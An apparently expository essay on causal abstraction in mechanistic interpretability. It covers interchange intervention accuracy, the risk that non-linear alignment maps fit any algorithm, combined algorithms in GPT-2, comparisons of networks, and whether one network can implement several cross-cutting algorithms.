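The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, including values that arise after earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which may seem the most doubtful, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.

We can see how the proof works in the AND network from the first section, whose hidden neurons are h₁ and h₂. (This example is a calculation based on their proof.) Replace the two activations with new coordinates, z₁ and z₂, as follows:

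| Input | (h₁, h₂) | (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.05) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0.05, 0.50) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.55) | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read the algorithm's V₁ from z₁ and its V₂ from z₂. A swap between different inputs produces a mixed pair such as (2, 3). No input produces any of the twelve mixed pairs, so we can choose which activations each one stands for.

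With the original neurons, swapping V₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) made the network wrongly output False. In the new coordinates, this swap produces (2, 3). We can let (2, 3) stand for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which make the network output True. If we also choose suitable activations for the other eleven pairs, the IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%.

The same trick works for an algorithm that checks whether the inputs differ and whether at least one is 1, then answers True if only the second condition holds. Only the choices for the mixed pairs change. The perfect score therefore depends on our choice of map and gives almost no evidence about how the network computes AND.

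Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One experiment used the earlier task of comparing two pairs of shapes. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that first compares the shapes within each pair dropped sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are stored earlier. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly. Even an untrained network reached an IIA above 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first shape, stayed near 50% with every type of map. They attributed this to their learned map not being powerful enough.

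Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and these maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their score roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

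The experiments show that a powerful enough invertible map can learn to produce the right answers during swaps, whatever the model can do. An algorithm that solves the task can therefore match, during swaps, a model that can't. Without a swap, the map changes nothing, because the experimenter applies it and then undoes it, so the model still answers wrongly. Since "do nothing" is also an intervention, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the model. The wrong answers also violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these models.

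Testing on new inputs gives some protection, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a sample. The learned maps worked on unseen sentences, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training.

The theorem also no longer applies if the maps are restricted to linear ones, but it is unclear when this restriction is justified. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models store some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week on a circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although such models do have linear features that need several dimensions. The two papers disagree partly over whether a circle inside a two-dimensional plane counts as linear.

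### Several algorithms for one language model

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, kept to linear maps and compared several algorithms on the same language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer they tested seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable:

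- one of the numbers: X, Y or Z
- the sum of two of them: X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z
- the full sum, X + Y + Z

They used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in a 256-dimensional part of the layer's activations.

The full sum fitted perfectly in every layer. In layers 1 to 4, the algorithms that store a single number also all had high IIA, so the model had not yet added anything. In layers 5 to 10, the single numbers and the two-number sums fitted partly, and X + Y fitted better than the other two sums. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y did better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not to Z when it processes Y. In layer 11, only the full sum fitted.

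It follows from the definitions that some of these algorithms are nested and others cross-cut. Suppose an early layer stores the three numbers in separate places, so that an experimenter can swap them independently. Then an algorithm with one variable for each number is valid. Dropping two of its variables leaves the algorithm that stores only X. Keeping only the sum of X and Y gives the X + Y algorithm, which is also valid because the output depends on X and Y only through their sum. The three-variable algorithm refines all seven.

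The X and X + Y algorithms cross-cut. If only the stored value of Y changes, the X algorithm merges the old and new states, while the X + Y algorithm separates them. If the stored X rises by one and the stored Y falls by one, the reverse happens. So the X + Y algorithm can be valid before the model has added anything, and a high IIA for it does not show that the model has added X and Y. Better evidence of addition is that the X and Y algorithms stop working. The full sum is valid in every layer for a similar reason, and Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

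The partial fits in the middle layers are harder to interpret. An algorithm for which 70% of swaps succeed could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. Pîslar and colleagues propose that the model might use different algorithms for different inputs. For example, a combined algorithm might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and otherwise use the trivial model. Such a mixture isn't a common refinement.

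They measure a combined algorithm's faithfulness by its IIA and its strength by the share of inputs assigned to something other than the trivial model. Using the trivial model for every input gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, and replacing it with a single substantial algorithm gives full strength but usually more errors. For a required level of faithfulness, their procedure finds the algorithm that covers the most inputs, assigns those inputs to it, and repeats with the rest.

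In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, single algorithms already covered every input. The second task was to find the truth value of expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. The table shows how many of these inputs different algorithms covered in layer 10 when every swap had to succeed.

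| Intermediate variables | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| Best single algorithm in either comparison | About half or less |
| X, and X after any negation in front of it | 75% |
| The operator in front of X, and X after applying De Morgan's laws | 88% |

(De Morgan's laws turn "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q".)

Part of this gain is built into the procedure. It starts with the single algorithm that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so a combination can never cover fewer inputs than its best member. The size of the gain is still informative, but the procedure uses the same swaps to choose the inputs for each algorithm and to score the result. The score also covers only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm, so even a perfect score doesn't show what happens when the base belongs to one algorithm and the source to another. The procedure returns lists of inputs,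 with no rule to explain why the model would treat them differently.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without first specifying that algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

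Researchers can't list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so they generate a sample. To compare two networks, they make variants of a network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether one variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if variants of the same network are always more similar, and 1 if each outcome is equally common, in which case the networks can't be distinguished this way.

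Sun and Toneva checked the score against known answers by writing six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count to detect duplicates. They produced 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

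They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task, and that each family's circuit is consistent across several sizes. The scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. There were some unexplained exceptions, such as a higher score between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 medium.

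A score like this can't distinguish nested algorithms from cross-cutting ones, because it is the same in both directions. The sorting procedures might score 0.43 because they share a coarser algorithm, "sort the list and compare it with the expected order", but sort differently. Two networks can be equivalent at this coarser level but not at the finer one. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction and argue that a notion of equivalence fails without one.

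The method also needs a starting circuit, since the circuit determines which components the experimenter may alter. If a network has thousands of valid circuits, as the small MNIST network does, a component outside one circuit may be inside another. Altering it would then preserve one explanation of the network but not the other, and the score could depend on which circuit the researchers found first.

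## Whether a network computes one algorithm or several

Interpretability researchers often ask which algorithm a network uses, as if there could be only one. The definitions and examples so far suggest an argument that there can be more:

1. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a valid causal abstraction of it.
2. Some networks have valid abstractions that cross-cut.
3. So some networks implement several algorithms, none of which is a summary of another.

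The conclusion follows from the premises. It also goes beyond the familiar point that a computer runs both machine code and a sorting program, because those two descriptions are nested.

The three-part XOR circuit, with h₁ = a XOR b, h₂ = b XOR c and h₃ = b, makes premise 2 true, because the left-first algorithm keeps only h₁ and the right-first algorithm keeps only h₂. The sign and parity models of multiplication also cross-cut, but they are a weaker example because one gives the sign of the product and the other its parity, so we could call them algorithms for two different tasks.

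For trained networks the evidence is weaker, because the large counts of explanations in small networks include many that joint swaps would rule out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in pre-trained language models from three families as they answer ordinary questions. It tests every subset of the group of neurons that a standard demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

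An alternative set of neurons is not yet a cross-cutting abstraction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the multiplicity to overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Here is a minimal case, worked out from the definitions:

h₁ = x  h₂ = x  y = h₁ or h₂

If we delete either copy of x, h₁ or h₂, by holding it at 0, the output is still right, so a deletion test finds two circuits, x → h₁ → y and x → h₂ → y. Neither is a valid abstraction. If x is 1 and a swap sets h₁ to 0, the first circuit predicts that y is 0, but h₂ keeps it at 1. The valid accounts are "y = h₁ or x", which leaves out h₂, and "y = h₂ or x", which leaves out h₁. These two accounts cross-cut, so redundancy can make premise 2 true, though not through the circuits that the deletion test finds.

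### Is a valid abstraction enough?

The most direct way to resist the conclusion is to reject premise 1 as too weak. Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a circuit that seems to support this objection. The task is to determine, given two pairs of bits, whether the bits are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Below, "(p = q)" is 1 if p and q are equal and 0 otherwise.

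Two-step algorithm: B₁ = (a₁ = a₂), B₂ = (a₃ = a₄), C = (B₁ = B₂)
Direct circuit: D₁ = (a₁ = a₂), D₂ = the final answer, computed from all four bits at once, C = D₂

Nothing in the direct circuit uses D₁, and no variable records whether a₃ equals a₄. Yet a one-to-one translation turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm by reading B₁ from D₁ and setting B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This works only if an intervention can replace a variable's equation as well as fix its value. To fix B₁ at 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also give D₂ a new equation, (a₃ = a₄). Adding that equation comes close to building the two-step algorithm into the circuit rather than finding it there.

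Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, relative to a chosen class of translations. If any translation is allowed, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar objections to early theories of computation, which required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts and their causal relations must match those of the algorithm. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that a causal requirement doesn't solve the problem if any mapping is allowed.

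They still keep the weak definition. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, the translation supplies an operation on the network that gives the predicted result, and operations on different variables don't interfere with one another. They think the two-step account of the direct circuit isn't false but explains little. We usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour already observed.

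Suppose a child can do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the two-step algorithm and can tell whether two arrows match, she should also manage with arrows pointing up or down, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. We would have no such reason to expect success from a system that works out the whole answer in one step.

This is a good reason to discount the direct circuit, but it doesn't help with the XOR pair, because both algorithms are right on all eight possible inputs and neither needs a translation. The sign and parity models likewise hold for all whole numbers.

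Sun and Toneva treat causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but think other theories must complement it. If they are right, premise 1 is false as stated, and the argument fails until someone says what else implementation requires and checks whether the XOR pair meets that requirement.

### A model that names the wrong cause

Another objection to premise 1 comes from a small puzzle that interpretability researchers have discussed online. It involves no strange translation:

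Low level: X₃ = X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₃
High level: Y₂ = Y₁, Y₃ = Y₂

The inputs are X₁ and X₂, and the output is X₅. X₁ causes the output, and X₂ does not affect it. But if the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the abstraction map computes Y₁ from X₂, Y₂ from X₃ and Y₃ from X₅, the high-level model seems to imply that X₂ causes the output.

The two models pass the two-route test. There are two allowed inputs, and for each we can leave X₃ alone, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1, and the models agree in all six cases. For example, when the input is (0, 0) and X₃ is fixed at 1, the low-level state is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which translates to (0, 1, 1). The high-level model with Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ fixed at 1 also gives (0, 1, 1). If we add the input (1, 0), the models disagree, because the low-level state translates to (0, 1, 1) but the high-level model gives (0, 0, 0).

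One defence is that the explanation should include the condition "X₁ = X₂", under which all its predictions are correct. The person who posed the puzzle agrees that the predictions are then correct but denies that this makes the explanation good. If we learn that a network adds its inputs, we can predict sums that nobody has tested, whereas an account that names the wrong input can't be extended to untested cases in this way.

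A commenter pointed out that every abstraction has this weakness, because for any finite set of inputs, some other low-level model behaves the same on all of them and differently on some other input. This is true, but it concerns what we can infer about a system we haven't fully examined. In the puzzle, we know every equation, and the cause given in the explanation still seems wrong.

The puzzle is a problem for exact transformations, because their list of interventions can be limited to those that set both inputs together. But if Y₁ has the cluster {X₂}, it isn't a problem for constructive abstraction as Geiger and colleagues define it. That definition also tests the intervention that sets only X₂ to 1, which leaves the output at its default of 0 while the high-level model predicts 1.

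We could instead give Y₁ the cluster {X₁, X₂}, with a map defined only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model then passes, but "read X₁" and "read X₂" are now the same map, because the two values never differ. The abstraction no longer gives a reason to prefer X₂ to X₁, and the mistake lies in the label. (These checks are calculations from the definitions.) The correct and incorrect accounts therefore divide the allowed states in the same way, so they don't cross-cut on those states. The two algorithms in the XOR pair, by contrast, remain valid and distinct when every input is allowed.

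### What stricter criteria would remove

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen premise 1. The table gives the result of applying each to the two cross-cutting pairs, worked out from the definitions.

| Criterion | Sign and parity | Left-first and right-first XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Test interventions on ignored variables too | Keeps both | Removes both |
| Allow only linear translations | Keeps both | Keeps both |
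| Match each mechanism | Keeps both | Removes both, if arrows without effect are banned |
| Prefer the simplest valid model | Prefers parity, if we count values | Tie |

Testing more interventions would not rule out the sign or parity model, because these models ignore no variables and already hold under every way of fixing variables. More joint swaps would not rule out the XOR algorithms either, because each already matches the circuit under every intervention that its alignment covers. Only interventions on the neurons they ignore would rule them out. Requiring a match under those interventions would also rule out the XOR algorithms' common refinement, which ignores h₃, and most short accounts of a large network.

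*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions as the main remedy for overdetermination. These interventions work on the redundant circuit above, where one swap refutes an explanation that survived deletion. But a refined test can only rule out explanations that are wrong about something it tests, and the XOR algorithms are right about everything they cover.

Neither pair uses a translation, so a limit on translations makes no difference. We could also limit how an abstraction merges values. If a network stores a whole number as a single activation, two cut-offs are enough to read its sign, but no finite number is enough to read its parity, which alternates from each number to the next. A rule that allowed only a few cut-offs would therefore exclude parity. But if another network stored the last binary digit in its own neuron, one cut-off would be enough to read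 parity. Whether the rule allowed parity would then depend on how the network stores numbers, which may be what we want from an account of that network.

Researchers have not agreed on how complex a map from a network to an algorithm may be. Sutter and colleagues argue that without requiring maps to be linear, we have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to depend on the kind of system and the task.

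For deterministic models, an abstraction fails the mechanism-level matching test in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* if one variable's cluster can influence another's by a path that avoids the clusters of the second variable's parents. In the multiplication model, X and Y are Z's parents and affect it directly, so the sign and parity abstractions both pass.

The left-first algorithm fails the criterion because its output has the parents P and c, but b also reaches the output through h₂ and h₃. The two contributions of b cancel, but no wiring that starts from h₁ and c alone can produce h₂ and h₃. The right-first algorithm fails because b reaches the output through h₁ and h₃. Their common refinement passes because its equation for y uses b. This outcome seems right, since the criterion removes two partial accounts and keeps a fuller one.

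However, we can write the left-first output as P XOR b XOR b XOR c, with an arrow from b to y. This gives the same values as before, but the algorithm now passes. To rule out the XOR pair, we also have to ban arrows that make no difference. Even with that ban, the two accounts of the redundant circuit, "h₁ or x" and "h₂ or x", both pass, because their arrows from x do make a difference. Mechanism-level matching therefore can't rule out every cross-cutting pair whose members ignore different variables.

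To choose the simplest valid abstraction, we first have to say what an explanation must keep, because otherwise the simplest one has no variables. If the explanation must keep the inputs and the output, the simplest choice is the function with no intermediate steps. If it must also have an intermediate variable, the two XOR algorithms are equally simple. Exchanging a with c and h₁ with h₂ leaves the circuit unchanged and turns each algorithm into the other, so any preference that doesn't depend on names must rank them equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about its own minimal example.

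If we prefer the abstraction with fewer values per variable, we will choose parity, which has two, over sign, which has three. But parity is no use to someone who wants to know whether a product is positive.

### Whether the common refinement is the real algorithm

One can also accept both premises but deny that much follows from them. Perhaps the common refinement is the real algorithm and the cross-cutting abstractions are partial views of it. This fits the XOR circuit well, since the model that keeps both h₁ and h₂ leaves little to disagree about. The same is true of the model with five kinds of number for sign and parity.

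In the redundant circuit, by contrast, a common refinement of the two accounts has to keep both copies of x, so it is the full circuit. The two particles on a ring, from an earlier section, have the same problem. The network itself is still one complete causal model that refines every abstraction of it. But for a language model, this makes "the real algorithm" the network with all its weights, which few people who ask for the algorithm would accept as an answer.

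It is also unclear where to stop refining. The remainder of a product on division by any whole number depends only on the remainders of its factors, so the model that keeps remainders on division by three is also a valid abstraction. This model cross-cuts the five-valued model, because 1 and 3 are both positive and odd but have different remainders, while 1 and 4 have the same remainder but different parities. We could combine the two models, then add remainders on division by five, seven and so on. A model that refines remainders on division by n needs at least n values for each variable, so no model with finitely many values refines them all. A common refinement of the abstractions we know about may therefore still capture only part of what the network computes.

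A more detailed or more accurate model is not always the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that almost implements the two-step algorithm but treats one pair of different inputs as the same. A perfectly accurate model would include this quirk in its equation for the intermediate variable, and under that model the network does exactly what it should. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits slightly worse. So if we also want to explain mistakes, we can't always choose the finest valid abstraction.

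### Accepting several algorithms

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view, on which explanations are simplified models that we judge by how well they support prediction and control. A network has no single correct explanation, because people want to know different things about it. But once we specify what we want to know, there is a fact about which explanation is best.

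The paper makes this precise by defining an interpretability task with three parts: a distribution over causal questions, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation e minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer

If exactly one explanation does so, apart from harmless relabelling, the task is identifiable. Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus this average when the questions are activation swaps and each answer is either right or wrong.

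We can apply this to the XOR circuit:

- If the questions only fix h₁, the left-first algorithm answers all of them, and the right-first algorithm has no variable for them.
- If the questions only fix h₂, the reverse is true.
- If they fix h₁ and h₂ in any combination, we need the common refinement.
- If they concern only ordinary inputs, both algorithms answer everything, but so does the bare function.

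The algorithms appear to tie at 100% accuracy because the usual test evaluates each one only on its own variable. When all the algorithms are tested on the same questions, the tie either disappears or holds only on questions that need no intermediate variable.

A realist may find this too permissive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In the XOR circuit, we have all the possible evidence, and it supports both algorithms. A realist can accept this, because h₁ really holds a XOR b and h₂ really holds b XOR c, but must give up the assumption that the circuit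 computes only one algorithm.

The more serious worry is that usefulness is a low standard. The paper takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics of the time appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. In a similar demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences, with non-trivial accuracy, from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with those from randomised networks. It also recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

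Philosophical work on causation offers some help with choosing a level of detail. Yablo's example of the bird, where "red" describes the cause better than "crimson", illustrates what he calls proportionality, the requirement that a cause include what matters to the effect and leave out what doesn't. James Woodward, who analyses causation in terms of interventions, similarly holds that a description of a cause should let us work out when the effect would have been different, and should not distinguish states that make no difference to the effect.

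Proportionality can determine which values of a variable to merge, but not which of two equally good variables to keep. For multiplication, it selects the sign model if the effect is the sign of the product and the parity model if the effect is its parity, but it doesn't select either as the model of the multiplier itself. It doesn't help with the XOR pair either, because h₁ and h₂ have two values each and changing either one alone always changes the output.

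The left-first algorithm gives the right output for all eight inputs, but someone who learns only that algorithm can't predict the effects of certain changes to the circuit. If h₂ gets stuck at 0, for example, the circuit outputs a. The right-first algorithm predicts this, since a XOR 0 is a, but the left-first algorithm has no variable for h₂. Because the left-first algorithm is an accurate but incomplete description of the circuit, they may also wrongly conclude that the circuit never computes b XOR c.
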